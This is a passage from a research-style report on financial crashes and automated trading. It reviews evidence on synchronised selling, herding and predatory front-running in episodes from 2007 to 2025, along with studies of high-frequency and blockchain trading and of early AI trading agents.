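The list shows that policymakers find the models useful, but it provides little evidence about learning traders because none of these uses involves them. It also uses a broad definition that includes most network models and system-wide stress tests. The banks' work on flash crashes is research rather than policy. In a 2018 Bank of England study, for example, faster trading made sudden crashes more common, and automatic trading halts made them rarer and smaller.

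Borsos and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is difficult when data are scarce and that tracing a simulated outcome back to the behaviour that caused it takes a lot of time and effort. A central bank can still use an imperfect model to find weaknesses worth investigating.

### Checks for any simulation paper

- Did the researchers switch off the supposed cause and run the model again?
- Which numbers come from data, and does the result survive other plausible values?
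- Does the model match anything that the researchers did not use to fit it?
- Do the traders' own orders move the price, and can buyers withdraw?
- How much practice did the programs need, and did the researchers also test programs trained separately or with other algorithms?
- If the traders are language models, do the test events come after the training cutoff, and does the result survive rewording?
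- Can the simulated traders adapt to the crash or rule under study?

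## Crashes reconstructed from trading records

Trading records rarely show why anyone sold, but investigators have reconstructed a few real crashes in enough detail to test some theoretical explanations.

### Similar portfolios in August 2007

Between 6 and 9 August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. The worst losses fell on quantitative market-neutral funds, which use formulas to choose which shares to buy and which to borrow and sell short. If the whole market falls, such a fund loses on the shares it owns but gains on those it has shorted.

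*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) proposes that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, which hurt other funds with similar positions. Suppose funds A and B both own share X and have both shorted share Y. If A needs cash, it sells X and buys back Y. X falls, Y rises, and B loses on both. B may then have to cut its own positions, which hurts every other fund with the same positions. The market as a whole may barely move, because the funds buy about as much as they sell.

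Hedge funds and their lenders keep the funds' records secret, so Khandani and Lo checked this against simulated portfolios that such funds might have held. They ranked the 1,500 shares in a broad American index by five common measures, including the company's book value relative to its share price and the share's return over the past year. For each measure, they simulated buying the top tenth of shares and shorting the bottom tenth.

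Trading was unusually heavy in shares near the top and bottom of these rankings, as we would expect if real funds were closing similar portfolios. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10 per cent of the differences in trading activity between shares, while before July they had always explained less than 5 per cent.

A second simulated strategy stood in for a market maker. Every five minutes, it bought the shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorted those that had risen most. This normally makes money, because an impatient trader's orders push prices too far and they then bounce back. It loses money when somebody keeps selling the same shares for hours. The table gives the strategy's average return for each holding period, in hundredths of a per cent.

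| Date | Held for 5 minutes | Held for 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 5.06 | 7.37 |
| 3 August | 4.28 | −0.62 |
| 6 August | −1.30 | −5.30 |
| 7 August | −1.12 | −15.43 |
| 8 August | −18.69 | −62.49 |
| 9 August | −9.82 | −26.06 |
| 10 August | −4.38 | −42.97 |
| 13 August | −4.90 | −28.69 |
| 14 August | 5.39 | 10.28 |

Khandani and Lo dated two waves of selling by observing when the simulated strategies began to behave oddly. The first lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and the second from the opening of the market on 6 August until about 1 p.m.

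These sales do not explain why losses jumped on 8 August, since the rankings had explained trading activity about as well earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo suspect that fast-trading hedge funds, which had been acting as market makers without any duty to do so, withdrew that day after two days of losses. The timing does not fit perfectly, because their separate measure of price impact, already high for weeks, jumped on 10 August, when prices were recovering.

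By the close on 13 August, all five simulated portfolios were within 2 per cent of their values on the morning of 8 August. This quick recovery suggests that selling pressure, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. Whether a trader benefited from the recovery depended largely on leverage. A fund that held the portfolio of past winners with leverage of 8 would have lost about 31 per cent on 8 and 9 August, and would have missed much of the rebound if it then cut its positions. A trader without that leverage who bought the fallen shares and shorted the risen ones on 8 August, and could wait five days, would have earned 8.2 per cent.

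Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move should practically never happen. The funds' risk models were probably wrong because they did not account for how many other funds held the same positions.

Nobody outside the industry knows what set off the first sale. In an earlier paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2007) thought a large fund or a bank's trading desk was probably forced to sell, perhaps by a margin call. A year later, they also considered that several managers might have independently decided to borrow less because of the trouble in mortgage markets, without realising how crowded their strategy was. Both explanations involve synchronised selling by funds with similar portfolios. The evidence for such selling is good but circumstantial, and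 Khandani and Lo describe their inferences as "indirect, tentative, and speculative". They could not detect herding or predatory trading with their method, because a simulated portfolio contains no information about what real managers believed or who bought back early.

### A large sale in May 2010

Investigators of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had the account records that Khandani and Lo lacked. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used data that identify the buyer and seller in every trade of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. They also quote at length from the official report by two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives some other figures from that report.

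| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
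| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back where it started |

The fund manager was hedging shares it already owned, so the sale that began the crash was voluntary. Its program followed the 9 per cent volume rule described earlier, regardless of price.

Kirilenko and colleagues defined intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small during the three days before the crash. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, so the intermediaries could absorb only roughly a sixth of the excess. Most of the rest went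 to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling the underlying shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Once the high-frequency traders had as many contracts as they wanted, they mostly passed them to one another, which the official report calls a "hot potato" effect. This trading made the market look busy when it had almost no buyers. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) argues that it also sped up the fund manager's program, which measured only volume. Under the 9 per cent rule, an extra 27,000 contracts of volume would allow the program to sell 2,430 more in the next minute, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed only 200.

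A 2011 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The later version found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price was the same during the fall as on the three days before. Both findings can be true, because a program that sells its contracts within seconds or minutes does little harm when others want to buy them and much more when nobody does. Ordinary market makers, unlike the high-frequency traders, changed their behaviour during the fall.

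### The dispute over the cause

The seller's program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, as buy orders dwindled. Its share of the whole day's trading therefore understates the seller's role in the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller's defenders cited this share, which was only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day.

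Other researchers have looked for the cause elsewhere. Kirilenko and colleagues describe several of their studies:

- The data firm Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that demanded immediate execution. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from helping the other.
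- Easley and co-authors found that market makers already faced an abnormal risk of trading with better-informed traders hours before the crash.

In 2015, the CFTC also blamed improper orders from one small futures trader. A commentary published by the Center for Financial Stability, *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets*, calls that explanation absurd. Most of these accounts can be true together, since a large sale does more damage in a market that is already thin. They differ on whether the same sale would have been harmless on a calmer day, and the records of a single crash are not enough to answer that.

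The account data show that intermediaries reached their limits at about the same time, which is a form of synchronisation. Forced sales came later and mostly in other markets. Falling share prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

The evidence for predatory trading is weaker. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the fund manager's program still had about 40,000 to sell. A predatory trader would do this, but so would any trader who wanted to hold less in a falling market. The high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern, which fits the wish to hold less better than it fits predation. The account records cannot establish herding either.

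### A price surge in October 2014

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staff of five American authorities, examines the next episode, a day when the price of government bonds rose and fell sharply with no large seller to blame. The report tracks the yield, which is the annual return to somebody who buys a bond and keeps it until repayment. The yield falls when the bond's price rises.

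At 8:30 a.m., figures for retail sales came out slightly worse than economists had expected. Past reactions suggested that the yield on ten-year bonds would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. Then, just after 9:33 and with no apparent news, it dropped from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes, and was back at 1.99 per cent five minutes later. Its range for the day was 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of them days with major policy news.

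The staff used records that identified each firm on the main electronic markets for bonds and bond futures, and compared them with records from 16 other days. Trading volume during those minutes was six to ten times normal, but the quantity of orders waiting in the book was about a fifth of its average for the year. Banks that deal in bonds widened their spreads and, for a time, offered few or no bonds for sale. Specialised trading firms, which trade almost entirely by computer, kept their spreads narrow but offered much smaller quantities.

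Members of the trading firms' association did continue to provide liquidity at tight spreads, as FIA (2015) stressed, but the market had little depth. A sale or purchase of $100 million of ten-year bonds, large but not unusual, would have used up the orders at the best price, and the rest would have traded at prices far from it.

One possible cause was a squeeze on investors who had bet that interest rates would rise. Leveraged bets on a rise in short-term rates had reached a record by the end of September, and funds were closing them at a loss in early October. Closing them meant buying, which pushed yields down further. This resembles the selling in theoretical models when traders reach their leverage limits, except that here the funds were buying. This buying may explain part of the morning's fall in yields, but not the sudden drop and rebound, because the firms' net positions changed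 only modestly during those minutes.

The staff found no single cause. They found that the futures exchange took longer to process orders just before the sharpest move, because traders were cancelling so many. Some firms also traded with themselves, usually because two of their programs traded with each other. Jaswal (2015), in *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'*, puts such trades at 14.9 per cent of trading in ten-year bonds and 11.5 per cent in the matching futures. Self-trading was common on other days too, so it is a doubtful explanation for that day's move.

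The records show that banks and trading firms reduced their orders together. More trades came from eager buyers as the price rose and from eager sellers as it fell, but this happens in most large price moves, so the records do not show herding. The staff also did not trace the move to any large order that others could have exploited. Their data left out banks' trades with their own customers and the markets for interest-rate swaps and options, so they could have missed a forced buyer there.

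### Automatic liquidations in October 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, investigators can often see which sales were forced. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. If a trader puts up $10 to hold a $100 position in bitcoin, the exchange's software closes the position as soon as the price has fallen by about 9 per cent and only $1 of the trader's money is left. It does this without a margin call, so the trader has no time to find more cash. Traders who bought at similar prices with similar leverage reach this limit at about the same time.

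On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than a tenth within hours. CoinGlass, a firm that collects exchanges' published data, counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in a day, most of them bets on rising prices. It said the true total was probably higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, did not publish every liquidation.

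If an exchange cannot close a losing position before the trader's money runs out, somebody else must bear the loss. Exchanges first use an insurance fund. If that is not enough, they close profitable positions on the other side, a process called auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange but can hurt a careful market maker. A firm that owns $100 of bitcoin and has shorted $100 of futures is safe whichever way the price moves. If the exchange closes the firm's futures position, the firm has $100 at risk and may sell its bitcoin or stop posting orders.

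The liquidation data are direct evidence of synchronised forced selling, whereas investigators of the 2007 losses had to infer it. The data do not show how much of the fall the liquidations caused, since the tariff news would have lowered prices anyway. Some traders suspected predation. A digital dollar called USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed near a dollar elsewhere, and Binance valued the USDe that traders had pledged as security at its own market price. Someone who knew this could have pushed that price down to force liquidations. But panicked selling in a thin market could have caused the same fall, and the public data do not identify the sellers.

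### Whether pauses stop a crash

A trading pause should help if crashes happen because buyers cannot arrive as fast as sellers. The best-known example is the five-second halt in 2010, which the exchange's software triggered when a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with a single-price auction, which discourages predatory trading in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

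The recovery supports the idea that the market had run short of buyers rather than lost confidence in American companies. According to FOW's account of the regulators' investigation, the large seller kept selling until 2:51. The price was already recovering by then, so the market could absorb the same program's sales once buyers had returned.

Buyers might have returned even without the pause, because contracts had become very cheap. In October 2014, bond prices reversed just as abruptly while trading continued, and the electronic markets for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. The 2010 pause also applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover.

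A trading pause can also speed up the selling it is meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. It reached both again on 7 January, hitting the second only a couple of minutes after trading had resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

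The likely mechanism is known as the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell at 2 p.m. and the index is already down 6 per cent at 11 a.m. If the market may close before lunch, she has good reason to sell immediately. Her sale brings the closure nearer and gives other investors the same reason, so investors' decisions to sell become strategic complements.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the level that triggers it. Optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. They must reduce their borrowing before the breaker closes the market, because they could not sell during the closure if bad news arrived. The price when the market closes therefore depends mainly on the pessimists, and volatility rises as the price nears the threshold.

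Evidence from other markets is mixed. Cho and co-authors (2003) studied Taiwanese shares, which could not move more than 7 per cent in a day. Prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, where a magnet effect would do the most harm. The Chinese case is also hard to interpret, because investors were worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Share prices fell further later that month, after the breaker had gone. The breaker may have sped up the selling on those two days, but it was not the only cause.

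The American and Chinese pauses differed in length and trigger, and both differences probably matter. A trader who cannot sell for five seconds loses little, but one who cannot sell until the next day may miss a margin payment. Traders could also watch the index approach China's fixed threshold, whereas the 2010 American trigger depended on a sudden jump between trades and gave them no fixed level to watch. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, which made matters worse because investors returned from the first pause knowing that a small further fall would end the day's trading. Simulations in which halts make crashes rarer are a poor guide to a rule like China's unless the simulated traders know the threshold.

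### Fixed rules and learning traders

None of these episodes is evidence that learning made a crash worse, because the algorithms mostly followed fixed rules, as far as the records show. The 2010 sell program sold a percentage of measured trading volume, and crypto exchanges liquidate positions by formula. Quantitative funds may have updated their forecasts with new data in 2007, but Khandani and Lo reproduced much of that week's disruption with simple rankings.

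The limits that forced or encouraged traders to sell do not depend on how a program chooses its trades. A learning trader with leverage of 10 would have lost its position in October 2025 just as a person would have. A learning market maker also needs some limit on its holdings, and many market makers could reach their limits at once, as they did in 2010. Proposals to switch off AI traders in a crisis have to allow for the loss of market makers' buy orders.

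Learning could change how traders respond to one another's rules, for better or worse. A program trained to sell at the lowest cost would probably have slowed down as the E-mini's price fell, instead of speeding up with the volume. But a program trained for profit might learn to sell when volume rises, ahead of sellers who trade more at those times. It might also learn to sell just before a circuit breaker closes the market, though China's breaker operated on only two days, far too few to learn from in live trading.

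## Herding and predation measured in everyday trading

Crash reconstructions cover a handful of days that investigators chose because something had gone wrong. Records of ordinary trading cover millions of trades, so researchers can measure how often traders act alike or exploit one another's orders, and how prices move afterwards.

### Counting buyers and sellers

The standard measure of herding comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Do Institutional Investors Destabilize Stock Prices?* For each share and each period, it is

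H = |B / (B + S) − p| − A

B is the number of funds that bought the share and S the number that sold it. The proportion of buyers across all shares in that period is p. A is the average gap expected by chance if each fund bought independently with probability p.

Suppose ten funds trade a share, eight buy and two sell, and p is 0.5. The gap between the proportion buying and p is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. If the ten funds traded independently, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.12, so H is 0.18. If five funds had bought and five had sold, H would be −0.12. Averaged over many shares, H is zero when funds trade independently and positive when they tend to trade the same shares in the same direction. Lakonishok and his co-authors found an average of only 0.027 among 769 American funds, most of which managed pensions.

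H is the same whether the eight funds copied one another or all read the same profit announcement, so it measures what this report calls herding and synchronisation together. It also misses selling that affects every share equally. If nine funds in ten are selling in every share, p is 0.1, the gap is close to zero, and H shows no herding, even during a crash.

*Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (2012) shows that H is a valid test of whether traders cluster, but can give a biased estimate of how much. Suppose funds lean 60 to 40 towards buying in half of all shares and towards selling in the rest. The average H is about 0.02 when ten funds trade each share and about 0.06 when a hundred do, although the funds' behaviour is the same. Using H to compare a few large trading firms with many small ones can therefore be misleading.

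Researchers can learn more by checking whether the price later reverses, as it should if the crowd pushed it too far but not if the crowd was acting on good information. Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, applied this test to American mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. Funds clustered little in the average share but much more in small companies. Over the next six months, the shares that crowds had bought did 4 per cent better than those they had sold, so this clustering probably helped prices adjust to news.

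### Computers that rarely trade with each other

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) uses EBS data from 2003 to 2007. EBS is an electronic market where banks trade currencies, and its records, unlike most trading records, show which orders came from a program. Over those years, algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing to more than half of the volume in the main currency pairs.

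Traders with the same strategy seldom trade with one another, because they all want to buy or all want to sell. The measure relies on this. In each trade, one side posts a price and the other accepts it. If programs and people were paired at random, both would accept programs' prices equally often.

| Euro–dollar trades, September to November 2007 | Price posted by a person | Price posted by a program |
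|---|---|---|
| Accepted by a person | 46.1% | 22.5% |
| Accepted by a program | 23.0% | 8.3% |

People traded on other people's prices about 2.05 times as much as on programs' prices, while programs traded on people's prices 2.77 times as much as on other programs' prices. The ratio of the second number to the first is 1.35, whereas random matching would give 1. Trades between two programs made up 8.3 per cent of the volume, below the 9.7 per cent expected under random matching.

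Across 2006 and 2007, the daily ratio averaged 1.45 for euro–dollar, 1.26 for dollar–yen and 1.69 for euro–yen. The daily ratio for euro–dollar was above 1 on all 498 days.

A high ratio could come from similar behaviour among programs or among people, because if programs trade less with each other than expected, people must too. Chaboud and colleagues think similar programs are the likelier explanation, partly because the ratio is highest for euro–yen. Many early programs looked for chances to profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. Programs that spot the same opportunity send the same order, and these orders make up a larger part of trading in euro–yen, the smallest of the three markets.

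This kind of similarity is useful in that opportunities to earn at least 0.01 per cent from such a round trip were rarer when programs' strategies were more alike. These opportunities existed about 0.5 per cent of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03 per cent by 2007. The researchers found no significant link between similarity and short-lived price swings that later reversed.

A simple comparison in an earlier version of Chaboud and colleagues' paper linked algorithmic trading to higher volatility in several cases, but volatile days may themselves attract programs. To correct for this, they used the proportion of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which cannot respond to one day's volatility because the equipment takes months to install. With this correction, more algorithmic trading went with lower volatility, though most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out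 no effect. A typical month's growth in algorithmic trading would have lowered the euro–dollar rate's annual volatility from about 6.8 to 6.7 per cent.

The same data show quite a different pattern on 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar in two bursts. In both, programs as a group sold dollars aggressively, while people's buying and selling nearly cancelled out. Observers blamed investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy higher-yielding currencies and were rushing to repay. Similar programs may have made the rush worse, but such a sharp rise can happen without them. The yen rose by about 7 per cent in one day in October 1998, before EBS allowed algorithmic trading.

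### Similar firms in calm markets

Data that identify individual firms can show whether competitors trade in the same direction. In *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2016) studied ten high-frequency trading firms and ten investment banks in 92 large British shares during the last four months of 2012. The sample contains about 25 million trades.

When one high-frequency firm bought aggressively, meaning it accepted a seller's price instead of posting its own, others tended to do the same within the next few trades. If each of the ten firms had bought 100 shares in one trade, the model predicts that together they would buy about 50 more in the next because of one another's purchases. The firms also built up and reduced their holdings together. The banks' aggressive orders were hardly related to one another, and a bank that reduced its holdings often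 sold to another bank.

This pattern could be herding, if firms react to one another's trades, or synchronisation, if some are merely slower to react to the same signal. The method counts both. To see whether the clustering distorted prices, Benos and colleagues gave each minute a score based on the herding measure:

score = number of aggressive buyers − half the number of aggressive traders

With seven firms buying and one selling, the score is 7 − 4, or 3. It ranges from −5, when all ten firms sell, to 5, when all ten buy.

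A one-point rise in the high-frequency firms' score went with a price rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in that minute, with the amount of buying held constant. The price did not fall back over the next five minutes, whereas part of the price change reversed when banks clustered. Benos and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency firms were trading on the same correct information. That is reasonable for price moves lasting a few minutes, but a crowd of traders can also push a price too far for an hour or a week, which a five-minute test would miss.

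Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017), in *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, studied 31 firms trading 52 large Canadian shares. They picked 30 days from June 2010 to March 2011: the ten with the largest market rises, the ten with the largest falls and the ten with the smallest moves. They looked for groups of firms active in the same shares in the same second, and found three common strategies, which seemed to be market making, arbitrage between exchanges and short-term bets on price direction. The 14 firms that followed these strategies accounted for 79 per cent of the 31 firms' trading volume.

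Most shares were less volatile from second to second when firms with the same strategy behaved more alike, and the relationship was strongest for market makers. Boehmer and colleagues think this is because similar market makers compete harder, which makes trading cheaper and helps prices reflect news faster. However, their main measure of similarity counts messages to the exchange, including cancellations, and ignores whether a firm is buying or selling. The result is therefore better evidence about competition than about joint selling.

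Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, compared trading with and without competition between high-frequency firms, and used a change in the minimum price step to separate the effect of competition from that of high-frequency trading in general. When the firms competed, they speculated more, liquidity worsened and short-term volatility rose. Similar firms may therefore affect the market differently depending on whether they compete to post prices or race to trade on the same forecast.

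### How calm averages fit with crashes

Correlated trading can lower volatility on average and still cause an occasional disaster. If it reduced volatility by 1 per cent on 249 trading days and doubled it on the 250th, the average effect over the year would still be a reduction of about 0.6 per cent. A sample of four months or 30 days may not include the bad day. Boehmer and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in a breakdown like the Flash Crash, and Chaboud and colleagues say only that correlation does no harm "at least not on average".

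The reason the firms act alike may also change from shared news on a normal day to shared limits on a very bad one, as it did for the intermediaries in the Flash Crash.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examines unusually large, sudden price moves. When one share moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average bought from eager sellers or sold to eager buyers, which steadied the price. When several shares moved sharply at once, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. There was little evidence that they caused the moves. The difference between the two cases fits the idea that a firm can absorb losses in one share but reaches its limits when many shares fall together, although the result alone does not show that limits were the reason.

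Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. Their study covered 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. The length of the window may explain some of the disagreement, because a firm that sells for one second and buys for the next nine can worsen a fall measured over 1.5 seconds but cushion one measured over ten.

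Systemic risk depends most on what happens when many shares fall at once, and the evidence from everyday trading is much less reassuring about those periods than the averages are.

### Investors who use generative AI

None of these datasets shows whether a program had learned anything, and all of them predate chatbots. To find out whether generative AI makes investors trade more alike, researchers need to know who uses it and separate its effect from other differences between users and non-users. Funds that adopt AI early may be larger, or prefer technology shares, and would then trade alike even without it.

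Meng and Chen's comparison of American funds, described earlier, had to rely on what advisers disclose about AI and found no clear difference.

ChatGPT outages offer a better comparison because users all lose access at the same moment, for reasons unrelated to the shares they trade. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume fell during outages, especially in shares of companies that had just released news. Some investors were therefore using ChatGPT to trade. Price swings also became smaller, which the researchers took to mean that fewer people were trading on information.

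Their study measures how much people traded, but the same design could also measure how alike their trades were. If a chatbot pushes small investors towards the same shares, their herding measure, H, should fall during outages and rise again when the service returns. A researcher would have to adjust for the lower number of traders during outages, since H depends on it.

### Trading against a fund in distress

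Predation is harder to measure than herding because researchers must know who was forced to sell and who else knew about it. The best-known case is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that bet that price gaps between similar bonds would close. At the start of 1998, it held more than $100 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of its own money. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt that August, investors rushed to buy the safest bonds, the gaps widened, and the fund lost most of its own money within weeks. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

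The fund had to show its positions to firms that might lend to it or buy its assets, and some of those firms traded in the same markets. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote a magazine report that Goldman Sachs and others sold what the fund needed to sell. Goldman acknowledged selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information. Many banks had copied the fund's bets and had their own reasons to get out, so it is hard to tell whether Goldman and the others were preying on the fund or were synchronised sellers like the funds in August 2007.

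*Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?* (Fang Cai, 2003) used records of American government bond futures to test for front-running, a narrower form of predation in which traders trade ahead of an order they know is coming. The records did not name customers, but the orders from one clearing firm closely matched what was known of LTCM's trading. Market makers on the exchange floor tended to trade in the same direction as those orders a minute or two before they went through, and many made unusually large profits. This is good evidence of front-running, though Cai had to infer that the customer was LTCM.

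In *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (2019), Andrea Barbon, Marco Di Maggio and colleagues studied large liquidations by institutional investors that pushed prices down temporarily. Other clients of the brokers who handled these sales were more likely to sell alongside the distressed fund than to buy from it. These clients made about 0.25 per cent over ten days, and the distressed fund's cost of selling rose by 40 per cent.

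The sellers shared a broker with the fund. If they had simply reacted to the falling price or to bad news, clients of other brokers should have sold too. The trading data contain no conversations, so the leak is an inference, and clients with similar strategies may choose the same broker. Even so, the study is the strongest statistical evidence here that traders prey on forced sales. It also supports the theoretical result that information about a forced sale does most harm when only a few traders have it.

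### Large orders without distress

Most large orders come from investors who are not in financial trouble. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares usually splits the sale into many small orders over several hours to avoid moving the price too far. A program that detects the pattern can predict the remaining orders.

Vincent van Kervel and Albert Menkveld, in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2019), found that fast traders changed sides while a large order was being carried out. At first they bought from a large seller, as market makers do. If the selling continued, they began to sell as well. Benos and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of the paper, report that the switch came after about two hours. They report that it came after about 15 minutes in a similar Canadian study by Korajczyk and Murphy. In both studies, the investor's trading costs rose substantially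 after the switch.

The firms' similarity may make the switch more expensive. Benos and colleagues suggest that if fast traders tend to act together, an investor will find many of them willing to trade at first and very few later. Synchronisation and predation would then reinforce each other, whereas a single firm changing sides would matter little if nine others were still buying.

The later trades may not be predatory. Van Kervel and Menkveld found the switch mainly in orders from investors who turned out to be well informed. A program that infers from persistent selling that a company is in trouble, and then sells, helps the price reach its correct level sooner. The investor loses money either way, but the price overshoots only if the fast traders sell too much and have to buy back.

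Fast traders also seem to anticipate other investors' orders in ordinary trading. *Do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure*, the study of Nasdaq trades mentioned earlier, found that fast traders' trades led those of other investors by more when the others were probably impatient, such as near the market's opening or on days of heavy, one-sided trading. Forced sellers are impatient too, so they may be especially exposed. In the British data, however, high-frequency firms' aggressive orders led the banks' orders no more than the banks' orders led theirs.

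The main contrary evidence comes from Bessembinder and colleagues' study of an oil futures fund. Every month the fund sells contracts that are about to expire and buys later ones, on dates it publishes in advance, so anybody can trade ahead of it. Yet on those days the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower than usual, more orders were waiting in the book, and more traders were supplying liquidity. The researchers found no evidence of systematic predation.

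These findings are compatible with those of Barbon and colleagues because the circumstances differed. The oil fund was not in danger, and everyone knew about its trades, which revealed nothing about the value of oil. In the liquidations that Barbon and colleagues studied, a few clients apparently knew of a sale that the rest of the market did not expect.

### Front-running on public blockchains

Researchers can observe automated front-running directly on a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read. On Ethereum, the main blockchain for automated trading, a transaction normally waits in a public queue before being added to the record. A bot can watch the queue and pay to have its own transaction processed first.

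In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before somebody else's purchase and sells just after it. Instead of an order book, many blockchain exchanges use a pool that holds two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $1,000,000, and a customer is about to spend $100,000 on coins.

| Step | Without the bot | With the bot |
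|---|---|---|
| Bot spends $50,000 | – | Receives 47.6 coins |
| Customer spends $100,000 | Receives 90.9 coins | Receives 82.8 coins |
| Bot sells its coins | – | Receives $59,706 |

The bot earns about $9,700 before fees, and the customer gets 9 per cent fewer coins. Customers can limit their loss by stating the worst price they will accept, but a bot can read that limit in the queue and push the price right up to it.

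In *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, Qin, Zhou and Gervais searched 32 months of Ethereum records, up to August 2021, and counted about 750,000 sandwich attacks, which earned $174 million, or about $230 each. On an ordinary exchange, a researcher who sees someone sell and later buy back can only guess at the reason. In the Ethereum records, the bot's two trades repeatedly come immediately before and after the customer's, which leaves little doubt about the intention.

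The customers in these attacks chose to trade, so the count measures front-running, not predation on forced sales. But forced sales are also visible in blockchain lending. If the coins securing a loan fall too far in value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take the coins at a discount. The study counted about 31,000 such liquidations, which earned the liquidators $89 million. Buying the coins is not predatory in itself. But the loans and their trigger prices are public, so a researcher could check whether the liquidator, or a linked account, had sold beforehand to push the price below the trigger.

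The results do not transfer easily to share trading, because stock exchanges do not publish orders before processing them or sell places in the queue. Bots can carry out sandwich attacks with a fixed formula, so the count shows that automated predation can become routine where it is profitable, even without learning. The count is probably too low, because some traders now send transactions through private channels that hide them from the public queue, and researchers see these only after they have been processed.

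### Measuring live AI agents

No study reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied a herding measure to live AI agents, although the standard measure requires only the direction of each agent's trades and a way to tell which orders came from AI.

Some live data come from Alpha Arena, a public contest that the survey describes, in which six leading language models traded cryptocurrency futures with real money. A snapshot of only six traders is weak evidence of herding, because if each chose long or short at random, at least five would be on the same side 22 per cent of the time. A longer record would help, but agents in a contest run by one organiser may receive similar instructions and data, so they would be a poor guide to agents built by rival firms.

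A useful study would cover many firms and record which model each agent used. It would need to measure the agents' total buying and selling as well as H, because H alone would miss a simultaneous sale of everything. Researchers could separate the influence of a shared model from that of shared news by studying the days on which a provider updates its model. If the agents that use it all change their trading then, while agents that use other models do not, the news cannot be the reason.

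## How much trading learning agents do, and how supervisors judge the risk

Whether the simulated results apply to today's markets depends partly on how many learning traders they contain. Surveys give only a rough estimate, because they count the firms that use AI, not the trades it makes.

### What British firms report

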